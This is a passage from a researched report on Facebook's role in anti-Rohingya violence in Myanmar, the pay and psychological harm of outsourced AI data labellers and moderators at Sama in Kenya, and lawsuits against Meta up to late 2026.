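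The Mandalay riots of July 2014 began after a false rumour that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman. Wirathu shared the rumour on Facebook. The fighting killed one Buddhist and one Muslim. Officials tried to reach Facebook, failed, and briefly blocked the site. The company later agreed to let the government report false stories by email, but officials had to translate them into English first. In 2015 Schissler and David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology centre Phandeeyar, each gave a talk about the danger at Facebook's headquarters. Madden says that he and his colleagues contacted Facebook "many dozens" of times over the following years.

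Facebook responded to some of this with a Burmese version of the site, the stickers and a few more reviewers. It still depended on volunteers when violence seemed close. In September 2017, during the army's campaign, chain messages warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and others warned Muslims of the reverse. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns in central Myanmar. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, later said that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped the messages. Six local organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

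These warnings weaken any claim that Facebook could not have foreseen the danger. Schissler had argued in a 2014 paper that social media could strengthen the justifications people use for mass violence. But the warnings don't show that heeding them would have stopped the army.

### The army's hidden pages

Much of the hatred came from an organised campaign. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had spent about five years running fake accounts, along with news and celebrity pages that hid their connection to the army. They attracted followers with entertainment and then used the pages to spread hatred of Muslims.

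The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for prosecutions, later confirmed that the army had run such a network. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analysed 43 pages that were active between July and December 2017. The pages looked unrelated, but many shared creators, administrators or editors. People often posted to several of them from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and identical material sometimes appeared on different pages within minutes. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the army. They found 10,485 items of hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

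Technical records are much stronger evidence of who ran a page than the tone of its posts. But the number of posts doesn't show how many people believed them or acted on them. The investigators said the network had the potential to reach millions, which doesn't show how many people it did reach.

Other campaigners worked in the open. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had more than 1.3 million followers on his Facebook page, where he declared on 1 September 2017 that Myanmar had no Rohingya race. Aung San Suu Kyi's official page carried photographs of people described as killed by "extremist Bengali terrorists". "Bengali" is a common term for the Rohingya that implies they are foreign. Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation, reportedly had over 100,000 members, and its campaign helped bring in discriminatory laws on race and religion in 2015, according to Rio's case study for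 the Toda Peace Institute (2025). It used local branches and sermons as well as Facebook pages. Facebook removed the commander's page and dozens of others in August 2018, a year after the attacks began and within a day of a UN report calling for his prosecution.

### What the investigations found

That UN report came from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission, a different body from the one that later analysed the army's pages. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes the Mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, telling journalists in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. In its report, the Mission used the milder word "significant". Its investigators interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses, and identified more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims.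 They linked several viral posts to particular acts of violence, a connection they considered "more than circumstantial", and recommended an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Chris Sidoti, one of the Mission's three members, told Amnesty that the Mission had no information about how Facebook's ranking worked.

In August 2018, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims still on Facebook, some of them up to six years old. Moderation had clearly failed. But the researchers were looking for hateful posts, so their collection can't show how common such posts were in an ordinary user's feed.

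Another researcher, Raymond Serrato, studied 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters. Interactions there tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017, around the time of the ARSA attacks. The timing suggests people were responding to news of the fighting, although the group may have made their response angrier.

Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that Facebook had become "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence" but that the relationship between posts and violence was "not fully understood". Human rights specialists criticised BSR for leaving out the effect of ranking, which the UN Mission had also left out.

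Amnesty tried to fill that gap in 2022. It interviewed ten Rohingya and twelve specialists, including former Meta staff, and also used the leaked documents. It concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. The wording comes from human rights standards for business, under which a company can contribute to a harm that someone else commits and that might have happened anyway. Someone could therefore accept Amnesty's conclusion and still think the army would have expelled the Rohingya without Facebook.

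In 2018 Meta gave a narrower account, admitting to poor moderation but not to promoting hatred through ranking. The company said that it had not been "doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used to foment division". Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, said it had been too slow to respond to concerns raised by people in Myanmar. Zuckerberg told the US Senate that hate speech was hard to judge without people who spoke the language, and promised to hire dozens more. NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar* reports a target of at least 100 by the end of that year. When Amnesty asked about the years before 2017, Meta said that it could not comment because of lawsuits. It may have had sound legal reasons, but it holds the data that could best settle whether its ranking promoted hatred.

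### How much Facebook added to the violence

The army planned and carried out the expulsion. It had run similar campaigns in 1978 and 1991–92, when almost nobody in Myanmar had a phone. It also had newspapers and television. In November 2016 a state newspaper ran an article that appeared to compare the Rohingya to fleas. Without Facebook, the generals would still have had the soldiers, the motive and other ways to spread propaganda.

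Facebook could still have made things worse by encouraging civilians to join in, by making it more dangerous to help the Rohingya or report on the attacks, or by persuading people elsewhere in Myanmar that the army was right. Public approval might have mattered because the country had recently begun to hold competitive elections, so an unpopular campaign could have reduced support for the army or its civilian partners. Rio considers this effect on public opinion the most important. She finds it hard to tie the killings to individual posts, but argues that years of propaganda on Facebook helped create overwhelming public support for the army's operations.

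Survey evidence gives some reason to doubt this. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) describes a 2018 survey of 4,280 people across Myanmar. Respondents were asked whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of a different ethnicity or religion. Facebook users were more tolerant than non-users, and the heaviest users were no less tolerant than other users.

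However, Facebook users were also younger, more urban and better educated, as Samet and his colleagues point out. They might have been even more tolerant without Facebook. Online rumours also reach people who are offline, which would make users and non-users more alike. And someone could be willing to work beside a Muslim and still believe that the army was fighting terrorists in Rakhine. The survey is good evidence that Facebook did not create Myanmar's intolerance, but weaker evidence on whether Facebook increased support for a particular military campaign.

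Mobile networks reached some parts of Myanmar before others, so the economist Tuuli Tähtinen could check whether fighting became more likely where people had a signal and could use Facebook. In a 2021 version of the study, she found that access reduced conflict on average, though it may have escalated conflict where tensions were already high. Tähtinen (2024), *When Facebook Is the Internet*, no longer found an association with conflict in general, except in the Rohingya crisis, where "suggestive evidence" linked Facebook access to a slightly higher probability of conflict.

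Her method can detect effects that differ from place to place, such as a rumour that brings out a mob, but would miss an effect that was the same everywhere. If propaganda seen in Yangon made the generals more confident of public support, soldiers would attack villages in Rakhine whether or not those villages had a signal. Her finding is evidence against a large local effect across the whole country, but it does not rule out the national effect that Rio describes.

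Stronger evidence that social media can cause violence comes from Germany, where Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees between 2015 and 2017. When anti-refugee posts became more common on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns with few. This alone could mean that both the posts and the attacks were responses to the news. But during local internet failures and Facebook outages, the extra attacks disappeared. An outage doesn't change how people already feel about refugees, so this is good evidence that Facebook was helping to turn hostility into violence. However, the German attackers were mostly civilians acting on their own, so the result is a better guide to the Mandalay riots than to an operation by soldiers under orders.

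The organisers of the Rwandan genocide relied on large numbers of ordinary people to take part, and radio helped recruit them. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a radio station calling for the killing of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the violence to the station. Myanmar's army had less need of recruits, so Facebook's direct effect on the killing was probably smaller than radio's in Rwanda, though vigilantes did take part in Rakhine.

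None of these studies separates the effect of ranking from the effect of people being able to post and share. Experiments that change users' feeds can do so, but researchers have run the main ones in the United States. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first. After three months, these users had seen fewer posts with insults and slurs, but their political attitudes had hardly changed. Meta had emergency measures in place to limit misinformation during part of the study, so the standard feed was probably less harmful than usual. In a later experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds for about ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

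In an experiment in Bosnia, people who deactivated their Facebook accounts came to view other ethnic groups less favourably, the opposite of what critics of Facebook expect (Reason 2021). One explanation is that their offline friends and neighbours mostly belonged to their own group. This may be relevant to Rakhine, where the authorities kept many Rohingya apart from their neighbours. But none of these experiments took place where an army was running hundreds of fake accounts, and they lasted only a few weeks or months, while the propaganda in Myanmar lasted five years.

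Facebook probably had its clearest effect on smaller incidents, such as the riots in Mandalay and the mob attacks of September 2017, when a false message spread quickly and violence followed within days. It also endangered individuals. The UN told one aid worker to leave the country after a copy of his passport went viral alongside calls to kill him. Facebook's effect on the expulsion of 700,000 people is less clear. It helped the army justify the expulsion and may have led more civilians to join in, but the army would probably have attacked anyway. Researchers can run a climate model without American emissions, but they have no comparable model of Myanmar without Facebook, so nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many additional deaths Facebook caused.

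## Data labelling: the work, the pay and the harm

Most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook in 2018 worked for Accenture, an outsourcing firm. AI companies also outsource much of their data labelling, the human work of sorting, describing or rating data used to train AI systems. This work overlaps with content moderation, and some outsourcing firms, including Sama in Nairobi, have done both. Unlike the Rohingya, labellers agreed to the work and were paid for it, so we need to compare any harm with what they would otherwise have been doing.

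### What labellers do

A company building a driverless car needs software that can find pedestrians in a photograph. A labeller draws a box around each pedestrian, and the computer stores its position with the word "pedestrian". During training, the software predicts where the boxes should go, and a program compares each prediction with the labeller's box. If the labeller's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 60%. The program adjusts the software slightly to increase the overlap, then repeats this for a huge number of images. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) lists image tagging and annotation among the tasks that Sama's staff did for clients such as Google and Walmart.

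Other labellers rate chatbot answers. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and a chatbot writes two answers, one recommending cool running water and the other butter. The labeller picks the first. A second AI system, known as a reward model, learns to predict such choices by giving every answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the usual formula for the chance that a labeller prefers A is:

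P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a labeller will pick A. If it gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the chance is 73%. Each time a labeller picks A, training raises A's score relative to B's. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the labellers' choices also affect answers to questions they never saw. In 2022 OpenAI described how ratings and sample answers from about 40 contractors had improved one of its models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

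To build a filter for abusive text, a company asks labellers to read thousands of passages and mark each one as, for example, hate speech, sexual abuse or harmless. A program learns from these labels to estimate how likely a new passage is to be abusive. If it gives 10% to a passage that a labeller marked as abusive, training raises that estimate. The company can then block anything above a chosen level, such as 80%. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, reports that OpenAI used labels from Kenya to build such a filter. Labellers had to read abusive text so that the filter, which became part of ChatGPT, could catch abusive answers before users saw them. The labels also helped OpenAI remove abusive text from its training data.

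The work can require more judgement than it seems. One Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent became ambiguous partway through. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

### From AI company to worker

AI companies usually buy labels from outsourcing firms or online platforms. Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, employed labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India, who worked fixed shifts in an office for a monthly salary. Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, treated its workers as independent contractors, who logged in from home and earned a small sum for each task. Contractors can choose their hours, but they earn nothing when there are no tasks, and usually nothing for time spent looking for work.

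The client chooses the task and agrees a price with the outsourcing firm, which sets its workers' pay. This makes it easy for each company to hold the other responsible. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was in charge of pay and counselling, while Sama pointed out that OpenAI's payment had to cover far more than wages. Meta has argued in Kenya's courts that it did not employ the moderators who worked on its content.

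Labellers often have to keep their work secret. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that former Sama employees submitted to a court an exit form that barred them from discussing the company or their work for five years. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses. Secrecy can protect users' private data, but it makes it harder for workers to compare their pay or warn applicants about the job. It is also one reason nobody has good figures on pay across the industry.

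### What OpenAI paid and what the workers received

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work. Perrigo interviewed four of them and examined payslips and other internal documents. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama disputed the take-home figures and said the range was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but did not specify which jobs paid the most.

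| | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, lowest figure (TIME) | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeller who exceeded all targets (TIME) | $1.44 | 12% |
| Senior labeller who met all targets (TIME) | $2.00 | 16% |
| Lowest pay (Sama) | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest pay (Sama) | $3.74 | 30% |

TIME's lowest hourly figure seems about right when checked against monthly pay. Junior labellers had a basic salary of about $170 and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, or about $240 in all. That comes to $1.33 an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts, or $1.21 over 22 shifts, the usual number at Sama according to Atkin and colleagues. TIME's figure may be slightly high unless it includes some performance pay.

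Sama said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of team leaders and of the analysts who checked the labels. It did not break the sum down, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 70% to 89% was profit.

Sama and its employees also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. At 250 passages a shift, a labeller would have just over two minutes for each passage and earn about 5 cents, while OpenAI paid Sama 45 cents. At 70, the labeller would have nearly eight minutes and earn 17 cents, while OpenAI paid $1.61. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and see a counsellor individually.

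OpenAI could easily have afforded higher wages. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, for which labellers would have taken home roughly $21,000 to $32,000. Doubling their pay would have cost about that much more. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a share sale that valued it at $29 billion. But paying Sama more would not have guaranteed higher wages, since the reported terms did not tie labellers' wages to what OpenAI paid.

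Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and said that OpenAI's later instructions included illegal categories. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted illegal images of children and that there had been a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. Managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material. One labeller recalled replying that the work was how they provided for their families.

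### Pay and conditions since 2025

No official statistics cover labellers' pay, so the evidence comes mostly from journalists, campaigners and court papers. In April 2025 The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that content moderators for Meta in Ghana earned a base salary of about 1,300 cedis ($85) a month, plus performance bonuses of up to about 4,900 cedis ($320). Their employer, the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance, replied that total pay was nearly ten times Ghana's minimum wage. Later that year The Guardian reported that Americans employed by a contractor to rate the answers of Google's chatbot started at $16 an hour.

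The gap within a single occupation is similar. According to Muthoni, 185 former moderators allege in a Kenyan lawsuit that people doing their job earned about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 in Europe and the United States. The companies deny the claims. Because $2.20 buys roughly as much in Kenya as $6 does in the United States, the difference in living standards is closer to three to one than to nine to one. The employer still saves the full difference in dollars.

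According to documents in a newer case, which 30 former workers filed against Meta and Sama in 2026, shifts were to lengthen from January 2026. They had been seven hours, with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for "well-being", and were to become eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. Kenyan labellers have also begun to organise. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Data Labelers Association's campaign against low pay for training AI, moderating content and running sex chatbots. A union in one country has limited power while clients can send the same files to another country, so its leverage may depend on joining with workers elsewhere.

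### Evidence of psychological harm

The best-known evidence comes from the Kenyan lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 former moderators. He diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and found severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81%, mostly at least a year after they had left the job. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* attributes the 81% to a TIME investigation from 2022, but the claimants' lawyers filed the diagnoses in December 2024.

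Clinical assessments are better evidence than a questionnaire, but these 144 people were seeking damages and had volunteered for assessment, and the most seriously affected may have been the most likely to sue. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe symptoms, the share among all claimants would still be 63% (117 of 185). The assessments had no comparison group of similar people in other jobs, and some moderators may have had earlier trauma, since Sama recruited people from countries at war to review posts in their languages. One described watching militants murder five men on his first day, and later reviewing videos of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Such work seems very likely to have made many of them ill, but neither the 81% nor the 63% is an estimate of the risk for moderators in general.

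Evidence from other countries is broadly consistent with the Kenyan diagnoses. For a 2025 report, the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines, and documented more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. It did not choose its interviewees at random. In a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who more often saw distressing material reported more distress and more symptoms of trauma. We would expect this pattern if the material caused the harm, although distressed people might also remember seeing more of it.

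Researchers can reduce the selection problem by surveying a whole workforce. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* covers 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company that serves the entertainment industry. The questionnaires were anonymous, but the company's managers sent out the link, and all participants were proficient in English. A survey at one company also can't show what happens at companies with worse support or more violent material.

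Individual cases can show that such an illness is possible, but not how common it is. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with PTSD seen at a hospital in Barcelona. Four people who labelled text for OpenAI told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage describing sexual abuse. All four said counselling was rare or unhelpful, whereas Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

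The risk depends heavily on the material. Someone who draws boxes around cars may be bored and badly paid but is unlikely to develop PTSD. However, new kinds of AI work bring back some of the dangers of content moderation. Red-teamers, for example, test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how they have to think of abusive requests, read the results and record how harmful they are. Like moderators, they repeatedly see disturbing text or images, and they also have to imagine them first.

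In February 2026, Sama employees who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched wearers and other people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. This work, too, was supposed to be safer than moderation. The people filmed did not know that strangers in Nairobi were watching. Many of them were presumably in rich countries, so in this case some of the harm fell on people in the countries that had bought the technology.

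### Pay against the alternatives

Sama told the Associated Press (2026) that it paid four times the local minimum wage. Atkin and colleagues put its pay at about two and a half times the minimum, while TIME found junior labellers earning less than Nairobi's minimum wage for receptionists, which was $1.52 an hour. All three claims can be roughly right, because Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs and places. Atkin and colleagues report average pay of $301 a month including benefits, or $1.52 an hour over 22 nine-hour shifts, which is far above the minimum for unskilled work and equal to the minimum for a receptionist. TIME's comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because it compares after-tax pay with a minimum that presumably applies before tax.

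Legal minimums also don't tell us what labellers would have earned elsewhere. Atkin and colleagues studied this with a randomised trial, in partnership with Sama. They took 1,115 young people from Nairobi who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital work, most of them from poor neighbourhoods, and divided them at random into three groups:

- 281 people received neither training nor a referral.
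- 286 people could take the course, but Sama would not consider them for a job afterwards.
- 548 people could take the course and then apply to Sama.

About 60% of participants had no job at the start. Two and a half years later, people in the group that could apply to Sama earned on average 37% more than those who received nothing. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. The group's unemployment rate was also 10 percentage points lower, and its members reported being more satisfied with their lives. Only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so if the whole earnings gain came from those who did, their earnings rose by roughly three quarters.

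The course alone did much less, so the benefit came mainly from the job rather than the skills. After 16 months, people who took the course without a referral were doing slightly worse than the comparison group, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs. By the end they earned 15% more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that a job at Sama was better than most applicants' alternatives. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gains reflect more able or ambitious applicants, and about 85% of the people in the main comparison answered the final survey. Part of the gain came from working longer hours. The group with referrals worked 22% more hours, so it earned only about 12% more per hour (1.37/1.22). Some of the final interviews took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Sama's staff could work from home and other people's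 incomes collapsed, but the results before the pandemic were similar.

The trial covered Sama's ordinary labelling work and did not test the effects of reading abusive text for OpenAI or moderating violent videos for Facebook. It can therefore be true both that labelling images raised incomes and that moderation made people ill. Sama's own claims of success rest on weaker evidence. Vota (2026) notes in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that only 32% of the former employees in one sample completed the company's follow-up survey, and people with good jobs may have been more willing to answer.

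### Can a better job still be exploitative?

Suppose a worker's best alternative pays $1 an hour and her labels are worth $10 an hour to the companies involved, after all their other costs. Any wage between $1 and $10 leaves everyone better off than no deal. If she earns $1.40, she gets 40 cents of the $9 gain, and the companies share the other $8.60. It makes sense for her to take the job, but the split may still be unfair.

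The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called cases like this mutually advantageous exploitation. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's life savings for a rescue leaves him better off but still takes unfair advantage of him. Philosophers disagree about what makes a price unfair. Wertheimer compared it with the price in a competitive market, and by that standard low pay for labelling may be fair, since many Kenyans can do the work and would accept the wage. Others think an employer who can afford it should pay enough for a decent life, whatever the market rate. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* makes the broader charge that AI concentrates wealth in richer countries while workers in the Global South have unstable jobs and low pay.

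Matt Zwolinski, who has defended sweatshops, points out that a company that hires poor people at low wages has done more for them than one that hires nobody, yet critics mostly condemn the first. Higher pay might also lead clients to move the work to a cheaper country or automate it. This is a serious objection to a rule that greatly raises labelling costs, but it is less convincing for the OpenAI project, where doubling take-home pay would have raised the total cost by only 11% to 16%.

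The objection also assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to. One of the moderators suing Meta says nobody warned him at his interview about what he would see, though the companies deny the claims. If he is right, he could not have weighed the wage against the risk of illness, so the fact that he took the job is weak evidence that it was good for him. Concealing a serious danger is harder to defend than paying low wages. A labeller who develops PTSD may be worse off than if she had never taken the job.

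### Fewer routine tasks and more specialists

As AI models improved, companies needed fewer people for simple labels and more who could find mistakes in code, medical advice or legal arguments. In June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, OpenAI said it was ending its work with the firm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had already begun to reduce that work and was using newer suppliers that recruited experts. That September, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and said it would expand its existing team of specialists tenfold. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, was then paying its contractors more than $85 an hour on average, nearly 40 times the wage that the Kenyan moderators reported.

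Software also does more of the routine work. For a 2023 dataset, Meta's researchers used human labels to train a model that outlines objects in photographs, and the model then produced more than 99% of the dataset's 1.1 billion outlines. In the same year, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT classified short texts more accurately than online workers in most of their tests, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Companies also use AI models to choose between chatbot answers. Labellers thus help build the systems that later replace them, and usually receive nothing when those systems are used.

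It is unclear how many routine jobs have disappeared so far, because nobody counted them well. Images may need human labels for longer than text, since the best models still make most of their mistakes on easy questions in visual perception. Some Kenyan doctors and programmers may benefit from the demand for specialists. But the young people Sama recruited typically had a high school certificate and little formal work experience, and a ten-day course would not prepare them to correct a chatbot's medical advice.

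### The 2026 layoffs

On 16 April 2026 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Most of them worked on that contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, and The Next Web reports that they had six days' notice. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama said that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement accused Meta of retaliating against the employees who had spoken to the Swedish newspapers about the smart glasses, and Meta did not respond. The timing fits his account, but Meta also had reason to leave a contractor whose staff had revealed users' private videos. Nothing in the published explanations suggests that automation replaced these jobs.

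At the average pay in the trial, 1,108 workers would lose about $4 million a year in wages and benefits. Kenyan law entitles redundant employees to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, so a junior labeller who had stayed at Sama for the average 25 months would get about a month's pay. People with savings or working relatives could manage for longer, but many of Sama's recruits came from poor neighbourhoods and had neither. Meta has to find other suppliers, but it keeps the labels it has paid for and any system it trained on them.

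The trial gives some reason to hope that former employees will find work. Participants who had left Sama by the final survey still earned more than the comparison group, which suggests that other employers valued their experience. Vota, who once promoted this kind of work as a way out of poverty, points out that they left one at a time, while Sama was hiring. They may also have been unusually employable, since the trial did not assign anyone to leave. Nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in one city in the same month.

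Vota also blames the organisations that backed Sama's model. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Sama about $1.6 million for work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, supported the idea as a development strategy. In Vota's view, neither allowed for the risk that one client would leave. A longer notice period, or a severance fund that clients paid into for each hour of work, would have shifted some of that risk to Meta. Clients might then have offered less work or lower rates, but workers would have known this in advance.

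In November, Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, citing the lawsuits against it (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Later that month, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Former employees with claims against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left, unless they can make Meta pay.

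## Lawsuits against Meta and its contractors, 2018 to 2026

Like Sama's former employees in Kenya, Rohingya and Ethiopians have brought claims against Meta, in their case over violence that they blame partly on Facebook. By early December 2026 no court had made a final award against Meta to any of these claimants, though Facebook had compensated its American moderators years earlier. Selena Scola, who reviewed posts in California for a staffing firm, sued in September 2018 after developing PTSD. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to about 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, who, like Sama's employees, had worked for contractors. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive much more. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing.

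| Claimants | Where and when they filed | What they asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rohingya refugees, for a larger group | California, 2021 | At least $150 billion | Dismissed, and appeal lost |
| Rohingya youth groups | OECD complaints process, 2021 | $1 million for education | Process cannot order payment |
| The Gambia, against Myanmar | International Court of Justice, 2019 | Reparation from Myanmar | Won, but Meta was not a party |
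| Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group | Kenya's High Court, 2022 | A $1.6 billion fund and safer ranking | Can go to trial |
| Daniel Motaung and more than 180 other moderators | Kenya's labour court, 2022 and 2023 | Money owed, damages and mental health care | Can go to trial |
| 30 former Sama workers | Kenya, 2026 | 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) | Recently filed |

### The Rohingya suit in California

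A Rohingya refugee sued Meta in December 2021 on behalf of a large group of others, and a second woman later joined her. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because its ranking spread hateful posts, and likes and comments then rewarded people for writing more of them. A federal judge dismissed the case as too late, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. The time limit was two years, and the first plaintiff had sued about three years after Facebook published BSR's assessment of its role in Myanmar.

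In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of a 1996 American law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the judges had to decide two disputed points:

1. Did the claim treat Meta as a publisher? They held that it did, because the court's earlier decisions count recommending posts as publishing, even when users never asked to see them.
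2. Did Meta help to create what was unlawful about the posts? They held that it did not. Facebook gave everyone the same empty box to write in, and its ranking favoured any post that drew a reaction, whether or not it attacked the Rohingya.

Calling Facebook a defective product did not help the Rohingya plaintiffs. The court had previously allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, but the harm to the Rohingya, unlike that danger, depended on what other users posted. Some claims about the design of Meta's platforms have therefore fared better. In August 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal against rulings that Section 230 did not block several claims over harm to children.

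The refugees also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. The judges accepted that Myanmar had an interest in protecting its people from attacks on Facebook, but found too little evidence of it in the country's law. The refugees' own expert could find no case in Myanmar about a social media company. The judges' reasoning puts people from poorer countries at a disadvantage, because a country whose courts have never dealt with a new technology will have little law that a US court could apply instead of American immunity rules.

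One argument, about Facebook's English-language form for reporting posts, might have survived, because the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim about Twitter's reporting system in 2025. But the refugees' lawyers raised the point only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the judges treated it as abandoned.

All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Marsha Berzon and William Fletcher would have let the case proceed if precedent had allowed it, because they see recommending a post as closer to matchmaking than to publishing. Ryan Nelson would remove protection from modern personalised algorithms, but he considered the one Facebook allegedly used in Myanmar more basic. An appeal court in another region had ruled in 2024 that Section 230 does not protect TikTok's recommendations, because they are the company's own speech.

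There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A company that could be sued over any of billions of posts might delete everything controversial, including Rohingya accounts of what the army was doing. This is a stronger argument for immunity when a company leaves a post online than when it chooses to show the post to thousands of people who had not looked for it.

The refugees asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On 3 November, three other judges on the court applied the same reading of Section 230 in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) to reject a claim that Instagram's recommendations had connected sex traffickers with victims. Even if the refugees win a rehearing, their case could still fail, because the appeal judges never decided whether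 they had sued too late. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complains in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that the judges could have settled the appeal on the time limit alone.

### A request for $1 million

Rohingya youth groups in the refugee camps of Bangladesh asked Facebook for $1 million to fund education, about what the company made in profit every 13 minutes in 2021. Amnesty reported that Facebook refused in February of that year, replying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities".

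In December 2021 the groups filed a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and each member government runs an office that receives such complaints and can offer mediation. The American office was considering the groups' complaint when Amnesty published its report in September 2022. The process is cheap and has no equivalent of Section 230, but companies can decline to take part and the office cannot make them pay.

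### The Gambia v. Myanmar

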